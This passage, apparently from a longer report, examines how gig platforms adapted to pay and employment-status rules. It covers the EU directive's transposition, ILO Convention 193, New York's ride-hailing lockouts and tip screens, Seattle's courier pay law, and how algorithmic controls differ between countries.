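In late November 2026, the campaign group Human Rights Watch counted three countries that had transposed the directive into national law: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that the country would be late. On 4 December the Hungarian news site 444, citing a survey by EUobserver, listed Lithuania as a fourth. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia met parts of the directive.

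These counts may differ because Lithuania acted late or because people disagree about what full transposition means. As recently as 27 October, The Legal 500 reported that no country had fully transposed the directive. In its statement on deadline day, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", but The Brussels Times' report of that statement doesn't include a count.

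The Commission can now open infringement proceedings. It first sends the government a written warning, and if that fails it can sue in the EU's Court of Justice. The court can order a lump-sum fine and a penalty for each day of delay. Human Rights Watch cites two cases from 2025. The court fined Germany €34 million for being late to write a whistleblower directive into national law, and it fined Spain €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day in a case about parents' and carers' rights.

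Such fines put only modest pressure on a large government. Spain's daily penalty comes to about €7.2 million a year. Even the Commission's lower estimate of the contributions governments would collect if workers were correctly classified averages about €59 million a year for each member state, although that estimate assumed the stronger 2021 proposal. Governments that have not acted to collect that money may not act to avoid a fine. The fines also would not compensate couriers who lost their accounts in the meantime.

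Some governments may also be waiting to see if the directive survives. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it, and Human Rights Watch, which opposes any such change, notes that the EU weakened its corporate sustainability rules earlier in 2026. If the EU weakened the directive before most countries had applied it, that would be a strong example for the erosion reading.

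The directive shows that governments can agree to limit algorithmic management despite a powerful industry's objections. That counts against the claim that economic power will always stop governments from correcting problems, although these governments still need workers and taxpayers. There is almost no evidence yet that the limits change what platforms do.

Because countries are transposing the directive at different times, researchers could compare those that did so in 2026 with later ones, to see whether reviewers reinstated more couriers or hourly pay rose. Some earlier figures could serve as a baseline. In a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, published in March 2026, respondents worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. In Germany, the Fairwork project found that only one of seven major platforms could show that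 its workers earned the minimum wage after expenses. The Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029, with particular attention to whether the presumption works.

### How many people it could affect

Human Rights Watch and 444 both put the number of EU platform workers at about 43 million. This figure was originally a forecast by the European Commission, which said in December 2021 that more than 28 million people worked through platforms and that it expected 43 million by 2025. Neither Human Rights Watch nor 444 cites a measurement showing that the forecast came true.

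Even the lower figure includes many people who did not do platform work full-time. On average, they spent 12.6 hours a week on paid tasks and 8.9 on unpaid ones, such as waiting for work. The Commission thought that about 5.5 million of the 28 million might be wrongly classified as self-employed and that the other 22.5 million were correctly classified.

The 5.5 million stand to gain most from the presumption. Human Rights Watch exaggerates when it warns that missing the deadline leaves most of 43 million workers without protections such as a minimum wage and sick pay. Many of them are probably self-employed under their country's law, so the directive would not give them those protections, although it would give them rights over data and automated decisions.

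### A global convention

The EU is no longer alone in making rules for platforms. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), the International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work, on 12 June 2026. Governments, employers and unions all vote at the ILO, and the count was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions.

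Unions had more success on collective rights than on employment status. The ILO's *Convention concerning Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) requires countries to promote freedom of association and collective bargaining for all platform workers, including the self-employed. But it contains no presumption of employment, as Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* points out. Countries must classify workers correctly, based mainly on the facts of the work. They must guarantee employees at least the applicable minimum wage, but they only have to consider extending a minimum wage to other workers.

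The convention is also weaker than the directive on deactivation. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains that, under the convention, workers must be able to request a written explanation and a review with appropriate human involvement. Software could therefore close our courier's account as long as a person was available to review the decision afterwards, whereas the directive requires a person to make the decision before she loses her income.

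A country can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if it first consults employers and unions and explains its reasons to the ILO. The International Trade Union Confederation sees this as a risk, according to The Straits Times' *World’s first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*. The Nation Thailand's *ILO adopts first global labour standard for gig workers, riders* reports that the head of the International Organisation of Employers welcomed each country's freedom to decide employment status under its own law.

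The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect in each of them 12 months later, once at least two have ratified, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027. The ILO cannot enforce it directly, though member states can file complaints that lead to investigations.

Several governments with large platform workforces may never ratify the convention. The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, while Britain and India abstained, according to The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). Uber drivers had already won worker status in Britain's highest court and employee status in New Zealand's, but neither country's government voted for the convention.

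## How platforms adapt to pay and status rules

A platform can change its app in a day, while a city may need a year of hearings to change a rule. If the erosion reading is right, companies will use this speed to escape expensive rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect regulation to be mostly a stopgap. New York, Seattle, Spain and Britain have all tried to make platforms pay workers more or treat them as something other than self-employed. In each place, companies responded by changing their software, their contracts or what they counted as work.

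### New York's formula for drivers' pay

New York City introduced minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers in 2019. A study for the city had found that 85% of them earned less than the equivalent of the minimum wage, according to a presentation by the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission (2025), which regulates the companies.

The minimum applies to each trip, so on its own it would leave drivers unpaid while they waited. The commission therefore takes a rate per mile, meant to cover the driver's costs, and a rate per minute, and divides both by the utilization rate, which is the share of working time that drivers spend with passengers. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) gives an example. If drivers log in for two million hours and have passengers for one million of them, the utilization rate is 50%. A trip worth $20 by time and distance must then pay $40.

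The city expected companies to respond by keeping drivers busier, mainly by not signing up new ones. The required pay per trip would fall as the utilization rate rose, but each driver would get more trips.

Until 2025, the commission calculated one industry-wide rate each January for the share of time drivers had passengers. If the rate was at least 53%, the formula divided base pay by 58% for the next year. If it was lower, the formula divided by the actual rate. For a trip with $20 in base pay, platforms therefore had to pay $34.48 if the rate was 53%, but $37.81, almost 10% more, if it was 52.9%.

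Logging idle drivers out was a quick way to stay above the threshold. Suppose drivers are logged in for 10,000 hours and have passengers for 5,200 of them, or 52%. If the companies lock drivers out for 400 of the idle hours, that share rises to about 54%, even though they carry the same number of passengers.

| | Without lockouts | With lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with passengers | 5,200 | 5,200 |
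| Hours logged in | 10,000 | 9,600 |
| Utilization rate | 52% | 54.2% |
| Rate the formula uses next year | 52% | 58% |
| Minimum pay for a $20 trip | $38.46 | $34.48 |

Drivers may spend those 400 hours parked with the app open, waiting to regain access. They are still idle, but the formula no longer counts that time.

### The lockouts of 2024

Uber began locking drivers out of its app in May 2024, according to Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024). Nikoloz Tsulukidze, a full-time driver, said it happened to him four or five times a day. He used to make $300 to $350 in ten hours and now barely made $170. Uber said it restricted access only when there were too many drivers for the demand. It also emailed drivers, urging them to tell the commission how its rules were affecting their earnings.

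The companies also said that lockouts were rare. Bloomberg then collected reports from more than 800 drivers over WhatsApp and concluded that lockouts were not rare, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Crowdsourcing Rideshare Driver Lockouts*. Bloomberg estimated that without lockouts the companies would probably have had to pay drivers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more, according to a repost by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

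The average driver's loss is harder to estimate. West Hawaii Today's *Uber and Lyft found a loophole in a driver pay law* (2024) reports that in a survey of more than 5,000 drivers by the Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers, 67% said they had lost at least $5,000 between late May and early December. Drivers who had lost money were probably more likely to respond. Uber pointed to city data showing that full-time drivers earned more overall in every month from May to October than a year earlier. But the city had raised pay per trip by 3.49% that February, and the data may have left out drivers whom lockouts kept from working full-time.

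The lockouts also spread from one company to the other. When Uber locked drivers out, they could log in to Lyft, which then had more idle drivers and more reason to lock them out too. Lyft said it started lockouts only after Uber did. The use of an industry-wide average added to the pressure by raising Uber's required pay when Lyft's drivers were idle. Uber's spokesperson complained that the rule "bizarrely holds Uber responsible for Lyft's failures".

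This is the kind of competitive pressure that the gradual disempowerment argument depends on, and within weeks it took away some of drivers' freedom to choose their hours. But much of the pressure came from the city's formula, so the city could remove that part by rewriting the formula.

### How the city rewrote the rule

The city first tried a deal, and in July 2024 the companies agreed to phase out lockouts. Uber stopped in September, but Lyft was still locking drivers out in December. amNewYork reported that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, another drivers' group, called the deal "phony" because Uber had in effect agreed to stop on condition that Lyft did more.

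Under rules that took effect in August 2025, the commission stopped recalculating the utilization rate automatically and fixed it at 53.3% for the time part of the formula. It based this figure on the 12 months to April 2024, the most recent year without lockouts. Locking drivers out therefore no longer lowers the following year's pay.

The commission also restricted lockouts directly. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a particular day. Once it has let a driver log in, it must generally keep the app open to them for 16 hours. The fine is $500 for each violation. Companies must also report when they make a driver unavailable and why. "Supply management" is one of the reasons they can report. They can still restrict a driver without notice if the driver turns down too many trips.

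Minimum pay rose by about 5%, to $29.07 for a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes. The original proposal would have raised it by roughly 6.1%, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Is Trying to End Uber, Lyft Driver Lockouts* (2025). Uber and Lyft objected that the commission had treated drivers' old cars as nearly worthless, and the commission accepted part of that argument.

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission now divides the mileage rate of 85 cents by a separate figure of 68.5%, the share of miles that drivers travel with a passenger. This gives a minimum of $1.24 a mile. Drivers commenting on the commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* (2025) said the change had cut their minimum from $1.41 a mile, which hurts those who make long, fast trips.

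The larger drawback of fixing the rate is that, in removing the reason for lockouts, the city also gave up the automatic penalty for having too many drivers. Suppose the companies sign up so many new drivers that the share of time drivers spend with passengers falls from 53.3% to 45%. If the formula divided by the actual share, the time part of a fare that is $20 before the division would rise from $37.52 to $44.44. Now it stays at $37.52 until the commission votes to change it.

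### Tip screens and waiting time in New York

New York set a separate hourly minimum for food couriers in December 2023, covering time spent waiting for orders as well as making deliveries. In the same week, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the option to tip from the checkout to a screen shown only after ordering. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that the average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 to 93 cents within a week, and later to 76 cents. Tips averaged $2.17 on apps that kept the option at checkout.

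The companies benefited even though they did not keep the missing tips. They had raised customers' fees to cover the new pay, and moving the tip to after checkout made the total at checkout look smaller, according to Bloomberg Government's *DoorDash, Uber Cost Drivers $550 Million in Tips, NYC Says* (2026). Customers who then left no tip offset some of the higher fees, and couriers lost that money.

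*DCWP Report Shows Uber and DoorDash Drove $550 Million in Delivery Worker* (2026), from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, put couriers' lost tips at more than $550 million. It also reported that their total pay had risen by $1.2 billion since the minimum pay rate began. If that total already accounts for the lost tips, the new screens offset a little under a third of what couriers would otherwise have gained. The rule left couriers better off even after the companies' response.

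Since 26 January 2026, apps have had to let customers tip before or during checkout and offer an option of at least 10%. Federal judges refused to block the change, according to Mondaq's *Courts Decline To Halt NYC Delivery Worker Amendments*. Tips then doubled, and couriers were on course to earn an extra $184 million a year, according to NYC CLC's *NYC Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* (2026). But doubling 76 cents gives about $1.50, well under half the old average on Uber Eats and DoorDash. Some customers may have lost the habit of tipping, or stopped because they now pay higher fees.

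Companies in New York pay couriers for waiting time, so they also have a reason to limit how many log in. The number making deliveries fell from 76,000 just before the rule to 70,000 at the end of 2025, and unproductive waiting time fell by three-quarters, according to the Center for New York City Affairs' *How New York Improved Worker Earnings*. The centre's James Parrott helped to evaluate and update the city's pay rules for ride-hailing drivers, so the centre is not neutral. Couriers who kept their access gained steadier work, while others lost access or the freedom to log on whenever they liked.

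Waiting time was also the main issue in a large underpayment case. In September 2026, DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million, most of it to more than 260,000 couriers. About $83 million settled a dispute over how to calculate pay for time spent online between deliveries, according to Black Enterprise's *DoorDash To Pay $131.5M After NYC Delivery Workers Were Unpaid* (2026). DoorDash apologised for other errors, which it blamed partly on technical bugs and complicated deliveries, such as those that crossed the city boundary. "Simply put, we screwed up," it said, as quoted in the Associated Press' *DoorDash to pay $131M for underpaying delivery workers in New York City* (2026). The median payment is about $48, but more than 4,000 couriers will get over $5,000.

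Investigators could establish all this because they had DoorDash's records of 152 million payments. The company must now send the city detailed data every month for three years. *NYC Seeks To Shut Down Delivery App Over Wage Violations* (Koo, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which the city moved to bar a delivery app from operating, using the app's own reports, which showed pay as low as $1.82 an hour.

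### Why Seattle's pay rule may have raised nobody's monthly earnings

Seattle's minimum pay for couriers took effect in January 2024 and applies to each delivery. Companies must pay 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 if that is more. Paid time starts when a courier accepts an order, so waiting for the next one is unpaid.

DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats each added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders. Uber Eats and Instacart also stopped letting customers tip at checkout, much as Uber Eats and DoorDash had done in New York the month before.

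In *Delivering Higher Pay?*, An, Garin and Kovak (2025) measured how couriers' earnings changed after Seattle's pay law took effect. They used Washington State records from August 2023 to July 2024 from Gridwise, an app that gig workers use to track their work across platforms. They mainly compared 377 regular couriers who had worked mostly in Seattle with 908 who had worked elsewhere in the state. The two groups' earnings had moved together in the months before the law. If they would have kept doing so without it, any gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the law.

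| Regular Seattle couriers | Before the law | Estimated effect of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per delivery | $4.88 | +$4.09 |
| Tips per delivery | $5.13 | −$1.51 |
| Total pay per delivery, including bonuses and adjustments | $10.37 | +$3.56 |
| Deliveries per month, for couriers still working | About 133 | −26% |
| Total monthly earnings | About $1,070, counting months without work | No lasting change |

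A courier who made 100 deliveries at $10.37 each would have earned $1,037. With 26% fewer deliveries at $13.93 each, the same courier would earn $1,031. Earnings did rise in the first month, before the number of deliveries fell.

Couriers do not seem to have gained free time either. An and colleagues found no clear fall in the hours they worked, although this estimate is imprecise. Waits between orders grew by about five minutes on Uber Eats and Grubhub, where the data were detailed enough to measure them. Couriers also travelled slightly further between jobs, so they were not just resting.

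Evasion explains only part of why couriers' monthly earnings did not rise. Uber Eats and Instacart chose to hide the tip option, and An and colleagues find that the extra base pay would have raised monthly earnings if tips per delivery had not fallen. They suggest that the companies may have wanted to soften the effect of higher fees on customers, or to turn couriers against the law so that the city would repeal it. But the higher pay per delivery also attracted new couriers, who were making most of Seattle's deliveries within three months. Total orders fell, so more people were sharing less work. The same thing can happen without a law. An earlier study of Uber, cited by An and colleagues, found that when the company itself raised pay per trip, more people drove, and longer waits between trips cancelled the gain in hourly earnings.

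The study is a working paper that follows couriers for only about six months after the law, and Gridwise covers perhaps 10% of the state's platform drivers. Couriers in the Seattle group made about half their deliveries in nearby areas, many of which the law did not cover, so the law's full effect on a delivery in Seattle would be larger than the table suggests. Occasional couriers may have gained slightly, but there was too little data to be sure.

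Seattle's own evaluation was more favourable. The city reported that pay had risen to $16 an hour, counting time spent looking for jobs, and that orders and the number of workers had grown, according to KUOW's *Seattle says gig workers are earning more since 2022 minimum pay law*. But DoorDash said its Seattle couriers earned over 20% less per hour on the app in 2024 than in 2023, according to *Seattle Report Says Gig Pay Law Lifts Delivery Worker Earnings*. Because the city was judging its own law and DoorDash opposed it, An and colleagues' study deserves more weight on the first six months. The city's figures cover 18 months, though, and demand may have recovered after the first six.

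The contrast with New York comes largely from who pays for couriers' waiting time. In Seattle, an extra idle courier costs the company nothing and helps customers get their food sooner. In New York, the company has to pay that courier, so it has a reason to limit how many people can log in. An and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to raise earnings through minimum pay wherever anyone can join, and that limits on joining would undermine the flexibility that attracts people to the work. If they are right, couriers have to give up some control over their hours to get higher pay, even when companies obey the rule.

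### What counts as working time in Britain

Similarly, Uber in Britain still leaves waiting out of drivers' working time, although the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Aslam* that it counts.

The definition of working time can decide whether Uber must top up a driver's pay to meet the minimum wage. A driver who earns the Oxford study's averages under dynamic pay makes about £36 an hour on Uber's definition, which excludes waiting, and £19 on the court's, which includes it. If fuel, insurance and the car cost him £8 for each hour he is available, he would clear about £21 an hour on Uber's definition and about £11 on the court's. A minimum wage of £12 would then require a top-up only under the court's definition.

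Uber's definition also keeps a growing surplus of drivers from triggering the minimum. If drivers spend twice as long waiting, each trip pays the same and Uber still appears to comply, as companies do in Seattle.

Uber did this by reading the judgment more narrowly and needed no new software. Its objection that drivers can wait on several apps at once has some force, since someone logged in to three apps should not get three minimum wages. But a regulator could divide the cost between the companies. New York avoids the problem in ride-hailing by calculating waiting time across the whole industry, though this also led Uber and Lyft to blame each other. Britain has no comparable formula for drivers' waiting time.

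### Glovo and Spain's rider law

Spain tried to change couriers' employment status with its 2021 rider law, which presumes that people who deliver for platforms are employees. Glovo continued to use self-employed couriers but redesigned its model to make them look more independent, much as Uber had done in California after AB 5.

Unlike California, Spain kept up the legal pressure. It fined Glovo, which switched to employing its couriers in 2025, about four years after the law.

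Employment gives couriers the protections they had lacked, but it lets the company set their shifts and tell them which orders to take. Companies had to make self-employed work at least look flexible, and they have less need to do so once they employ their couriers. Spanish couriers may therefore have gained security but lost discretion over their work, much as New York's couriers gained pay but lost some freedom to log on.

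### Whether regulators caught up

The delays below run from the start of each workaround, or from the law or ruling where the date of the workaround is unclear.

| Rule | What companies did | What regulators did next | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York ride-hailing pay | Locked out idle drivers | Fixed the utilization rate and restricted lockouts | 15 months from the 2024 lockouts |
| New York courier pay | Moved tips to after checkout | Required a tip option at checkout | About two years |
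| New York courier pay | DoorDash left out some waiting time | Recovered the money and required monthly data | Nearly three years |
| Seattle courier pay | Added fees, and some apps moved tips | Published a favourable review | Tip screens not addressed by the review |
| Spain's rider law | Glovo redesigned self-employment | Fined Glovo, which then employed couriers | About four years |
| Worker status in Britain | Uber excluded waiting time | No comparable rule on waiting time | Unresolved in 2025, four years after the ruling |

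New York responded fastest and had the most information about what the companies were doing. The Taxi and Limousine Commission receives monthly records of drivers' trips, locations and time online, and it can change its formula without a new law. Investigators in the DoorDash case could also check DoorDash's calculations against the company's payment records.

But the city acted because of political pressure, not data. Uber and Lyft had already locked drivers out in 2019 and stopped only when the pandemic began. The commission left the incentive in place for five more years. It changed the rule after Bloomberg exposed the lockouts and thousands of drivers protested, including nearly 3,000 who marched to Uber's headquarters. The tipping rule also needed political support, because the City Council had to override the mayor's veto of the wider package of courier protections.

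The New York cases fit the resistance reading better than the claim that costly rules simply fail. Companies found expensive loopholes, but the city closed them and workers kept much of the money. The record is weaker elsewhere, and even New York's successes left companies with a reason to try again, because a company that finds a legal way around a pay rule can keep what it saves before the city closes the loophole. DoorDash's couriers will receive roughly twice what it underpaid them, according to Mondaq's *Landmark DoorDash Settlement Confirms NYC DCWP’s Aggressive Enforcement Posture* (2026), because the city accused the company of breaking the law. But moving the tip screen broke no rule at the time, and the 2026 requirement does not return the $550 million.

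## Whether platforms use the same controls in every country

Uber Eats made the same change to tipping in New York and Seattle. If competition makes tight control of workers unavoidable, we should expect companies to repeat and copy such tactics everywhere, and their controls to become more alike across countries.

Suppose a strict platform penalises couriers who turn down awkward orders, and this saves it 50 cents a delivery. It can then charge customers less than a lenient rival. The rival has to adopt the same penalties, shrink or leave the market, so after several years the platforms still in business should all be strict. If strict and lenient platforms that do similar work both survive, competition is putting less pressure on them than the erosion reading requires.

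A platform can be lenient about one thing and strict about another, so the test has to be applied to each control separately.

### Instacart and its American rivals

Controls varied a good deal even within the United States. For *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work*, Griesbach, Reich and colleagues (2019) surveyed 955 American delivery workers and interviewed 55 of them between October 2018 and February 2019. Every platform they studied treated its workers as independent contractors and used software to assign and evaluate their work. But Instacart controlled workers' time and choices much more tightly than the others, which included DoorDash, Postmates and Uber Eats.

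Instacart workers signed up for shifts a week ahead. Those with "early access" chose theirs on Sunday, while the rest waited until Wednesday, when there were often few shifts left. To keep early access, a worker had to work 90 hours over three weeks, or an average of 25 hours per weekend over three weekends. Workers also lost it if they had more than five "reliability incidents", such as cancelling a shift at short notice, in 30 days.

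Turning down an order was also harder on Instacart. DoorDash and Postmates workers could decline with a button. Instacart had no such button, so workers had to let their phones ping for four minutes until the offer expired. Ignoring four offers in a row got them removed from the shift. One worker in New York state ignored the same badly paid order 27 times in an afternoon.

| Average survey response | Mainly on Instacart | Mainly on other platforms |
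|---|---|---|
| Hourly earnings, with tips and after expenses | $13.09 | $13.51 |
| Hours worked per week | 32 | 24 |
| Share of working time spent waiting | 20% | 13% |
| "App is fair to me", from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Job satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Instacart workers did not earn more in return for the tighter control. The gaps in fairness and satisfaction remained large after Griesbach and colleagues accounted for workers' backgrounds, earnings and hours. But they recruited people through Facebook, so the sample is not representative, and a grocery workers' union helped fund the study. Instacart also changed its pay system and began counting tips towards its guarantees during the fieldwork, which probably made its workers unhappier than usual. The evidence about the rules on shifts and refusals is stronger, because those rules applied to workers whether or not they answered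 the survey.

Strict controls had not stopped Instacart from becoming the largest grocery-delivery platform, but its less strict rivals were also in business. Groceries may need firmer scheduling than restaurant meals because someone has to collect the items in the shop first. But Shipt also delivered mainly groceries, and a woman who had worked for both platforms thought her hours were less secure at Instacart than at Shipt.

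By the time the study came out, Instacart had added an option to take orders without signing up for a shift. This made it more like its rivals by giving workers more freedom over when they worked, which is the opposite of what the erosion reading predicts. But the rivals pressed workers to comply in other ways. DoorDash could deactivate people whose last 100 ratings averaged below 4.2 stars, and one worker said it reserved bonuses at busy times for those who accepted about 80% of orders.

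### Foodora, Just Eat and Wolt

Denmark and Norway allow a closer comparison because some of the same companies have operated in both. A chapter by Oppegaard, Bråten and colleagues (2024) in *The Working Environment of the Future* compares three delivery platforms in the two countries. It draws on interviews with 17 couriers, as well as managers and union representatives, in 2022 and 2023.

| | Foodora employees, Norway | Foodora freelancers, Norway and Denmark | Just Eat, Denmark | Wolt, Norway and Denmark |
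|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Employees with a collective agreement | Self-employed | Employees with a collective agreement | Self-employed |
| Pay | Hourly, plus commission | Per delivery | Hourly, with supplements for unsocial hours | Per delivery |
| Hours | Shifts, with ten hours a week guaranteed | Shifts | Shifts, with eight hours a week guaranteed | Log on at any time |
| Declining orders | Not allowed | Allowed, but it can lead to worse shifts | Not allowed | Allowed |
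| Incentives to work faster | Commission and performance ranking | Pay per delivery and performance ranking | Bonuses and competitions | Pay per delivery |

Foodora signed its Norwegian agreement in 2019, after many couriers mobilised. Norwegian law also helped them. It lets part-time staff demand a contract for the hours they actually work over a longer period, and many Foodora couriers have used this right to get more than ten guaranteed hours. In Finland, Foodora couriers campaigned without employee status. AlgorithmWatch's *How to unionize when your boss is an algorithm and you’re self-employed* describes a campaign spokesperson who felt able to take the role because he did not rely entirely on Foodora for his living.

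Foodora also began using freelancers in Norway in 2019. During the pandemic it introduced a system that ranks both employees and freelancers in ten groups, based partly on how often they accept orders and whether they turn up for shifts. The top group chooses its shifts first. Foodora used the same system in Denmark. The agreement changed employees' status and pay, but Foodora still introduced a new form of ranking after signing it. Foodora could also put employees "on pause", temporarily suspending them from the app, if they responded too slowly.

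Wolt gives couriers more discretion than Foodora does. Wolt's offers include the pick-up point, destination, distance and fee, and couriers can reject them. Kusk and Bossen (2022), in *Working with Wolt*, an ethnographic study, call Wolt's algorithmic management "lenient". Wolt has published reports on how its software works, and says it considers couriers' location, availability and vehicle type, among other things, when offering deliveries. Kayser-Bril (2022), in *Wolt*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, notes that nobody had independently audited the first of these reports. Three couriers in Denmark, Germany and Slovakia told him that it was accurate on many points but did not always match their experience.

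Wolt is not as lenient about pay. In 2021 it cut the fee it paid couriers per delivery in Denmark and removed a weekend bonus, and couriers demonstrated in Copenhagen. In 2023 it introduced a more "dynamic" way of setting fees, which couriers called a disguised pay cut. Just Eat couriers can't refuse orders, but they know how much they will earn per hour. One described waiting for orders as relaxing.

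Laws on worker status help explain why Wolt exerts little control over its couriers, since giving freelancers instructions can make them look like employees. Foodora told a Norwegian government committee that, for this reason, it had stopped requiring freelancers to wear helmets. These laws can therefore discourage companies from setting safety rules as well as from punishing couriers who refuse deliveries.

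Many couriers may prefer Wolt's arrangement. Wolt's *Nordic couriers overwhelmingly prefer flexible work* (2022) reports that external surveys in four Nordic countries found strong support for the company's freelance model. Wolt commissioned the surveys and had an interest in the result, but independent evidence on who does the work makes it plausible. *Working time patterns on digital platforms* (2025), from FAOS, a research centre at the University of Copenhagen, summarises a study of six years of Danish Wolt data. Most couriers worked either sporadically or part-time for a limited period. Someone who delivers on a few evenings has little use for guaranteed hours, although the minority who work nearly full-time might value them.

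The Nordic researchers found that conditions were largely the same in Denmark and Norway but varied by company. Laursen, Nielsen and Dyreborg (2021), in *Young Workers on Digital Labor Platforms*, also found that the degree of control varied between platforms in Denmark. These differences between companies fit poorly with the erosion reading, which predicts that rivals will converge. They also fit poorly with a simple version of the resistance reading, in which national institutions produce one distinctive way of treating couriers. However, Denmark and Norway are neighbours with similar labour traditions, so comparing them is not a hard test of the resistance reading.

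*Unveiling ‘Algorithm Governance’*, an essay on Belgian food delivery, describes a similar split. Just Eat Takeaway's couriers had employment contracts, often through an intermediary, while Deliveroo paid self-employed couriers per delivery. Just Eat Takeaway used performance ratings to decide which couriers could become "driver captains" with stable, direct jobs. Deliveroo benefited from a 2016 Belgian law that taxed platform earnings at only 10%, up to about €7,170 a year, which gave it a reason not to copy Just Eat Takeaway.

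### German couriers with a works council

Lieferando, Germany's leading delivery service, has had a works council since 2018, when its couriers founded the sector's first. German works councils have legal rights over some of an employer's decisions, so Lieferando's couriers can have a say in those decisions, unlike drivers for most ride-hailing apps.

*Algorithmic Management in the Food-Delivery Sector* (Wotschack, Hellbach and Butollo, 2024) examines a large, unnamed German delivery company. The company employed its couriers on fixed-term or permanent contracts and had accepted a works council after long disputes. Its app continually recorded couriers' location, speed, route, response time and delivery time, which was enough to rank them as Foodora did. But the researchers found no evidence that the company used the data to profile or discipline individuals.

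The study suggests that two companies can collect much the same data and use it differently. It does not show that the works council made the difference, because the company may never have wanted to rank couriers. The evidence is also thin, because the researchers interviewed only 11 people in 2022 and 2023, mostly managers, worker representatives or outside experts, and couriers might not know how the company used their data.

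The works council and union at this company were mostly concerned with insecure jobs and poor working conditions rather than software. A German courier can therefore have employee status, a works council and an app that does not rank her, and still have a precarious job.

### Common rules in China and weak protection in India

China shows that state pressure, as well as competition, can make platforms alike. Its delivery industry is enormous, and *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) drew on behavioural data from 100,000 couriers alone. Under state pressure, Meituan and its rival Taobao Flash Shopping both replaced late-delivery fines with points, a milder penalty.

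The two companies now use similar points systems, but this does not by itself show that competition forced them to. The convergence supports the erosion reading only if it came from companies copying controls that win them business.

Companies in India seem to have faced fewer restrictions. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 gig workers and 21 other people with knowledge of the industry. Workers did not understand how platforms set their pay or assigned jobs, and they objected to penalties for things they could not control, such as traffic. Some penalties could wipe out a week's income. Interviewees also described platforms deactivating workers without due process. Workers with complicated problems often had only a chat window for help and wanted a way to reach a person.

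Much of this resembles what American drivers told Rosenblat and Stark a decade earlier. Indian platforms use selfie checks and location tracking, as Uber does in other countries. Workers in the Indian study generally believed that people behind the app made the decisions, which is true in that people choose the rules.

The clearest differences are in workers' protection against losing their accounts. For example, Uber's rule on cancellations is stricter in India than in Minnesota. The Indian states of Rajasthan, Karnataka, Jharkhand, Bihar and Telangana have proposed or passed laws that cover complaints, deactivation, algorithms and social security contributions, but Kumar and Narayanan say they have been implemented unevenly. If these laws work, the gap should narrow.

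The study's sixteen workers cannot represent an industry that employed an estimated 7.7 million people in 2020–21. One of its two authors had worked for an Indian gig platform, which provided inside knowledge but may have influenced the study's aim of finding a "pragmatic middle path".

### Why countries responded differently to Uber

How platforms treat workers depends partly on political decisions made soon after the platforms enter a country. *Regulating Uber* (Thelen, 2018) compares how the United States, Germany and Sweden responded to the company. Thelen interviewed the interest groups involved and coded 631 newspaper articles to see which issues and organisations featured most.

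All three countries had taxi companies that wanted protection from Uber, but the conflict took a different form in each. American cities mostly set their own taxi rules, so Uber could win them over one at a time. It also mobilised its passengers. When New York's mayor proposed capping the number of Uber cars, the company added a tab to its app that let users complain to the city. Politicians did not want to seem hostile to a popular new service, and most cities let ordinary people drive for Uber in their own cars without a commercial licence.

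German taxi companies' national associations went to court quickly. Uber launched its cheap service, which used unlicensed drivers, in April 2014, and by March 2015 a Frankfurt court had effectively banned it nationwide. Uber therefore had little time to build a loyal following. The taxi companies also presented themselves as part of a well-run public transport system that Uber was undermining, and politicians of left and right agreed.

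Sweden had deregulated its taxis in 1990, so Uber fitted in more easily. The dispute there was about tax. Uber sent drivers their share of each fare from the Netherlands, which left Swedish tax officials without a record of what the drivers earned. Taxi companies, unions and tax authorities formed an alliance and argued that the welfare state depended on everyone paying tax. Uber dropped its unlicensed service in 2016 but kept the licensed one.

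Union strength alone does not explain these results. Swedish unions are much stronger than American ones, yet drivers' employment status was less contested in Sweden, because people there get most benefits whether or not they are employees. Unions appeared in 15% of the American articles, 8% of the Swedish ones and 4% of the German ones. These counts measure what journalists covered, which is not quite the same as who had influence, but Thelen's interviews and case histories support her account.

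Her explanation works better for licences and taxes than for how the app controls drivers. Germany and Sweden stopped Uber from using unlicensed drivers, but neither dispute was mainly about how it rated drivers or assigned trips. In the United States, *The regulation of labor platforms* found that labour was the least regulated part of Uber's business and that elected bodies had hardly discussed it. A country can therefore enforce its licensing rules against Uber while barely changing how the company manages drivers.

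National patterns can also change. Thelen used the United States as her example of a country that accommodated Uber, and a year later New York City began to enforce minimum pay for its drivers. But she thinks change gets harder with time. In a 2019 lecture reported by STIAS, a South African research institute, she said that countries had to act quickly or win consumers over, because no politician wants to take away a service that people have come to rely on.

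### How much the surviving differences prove

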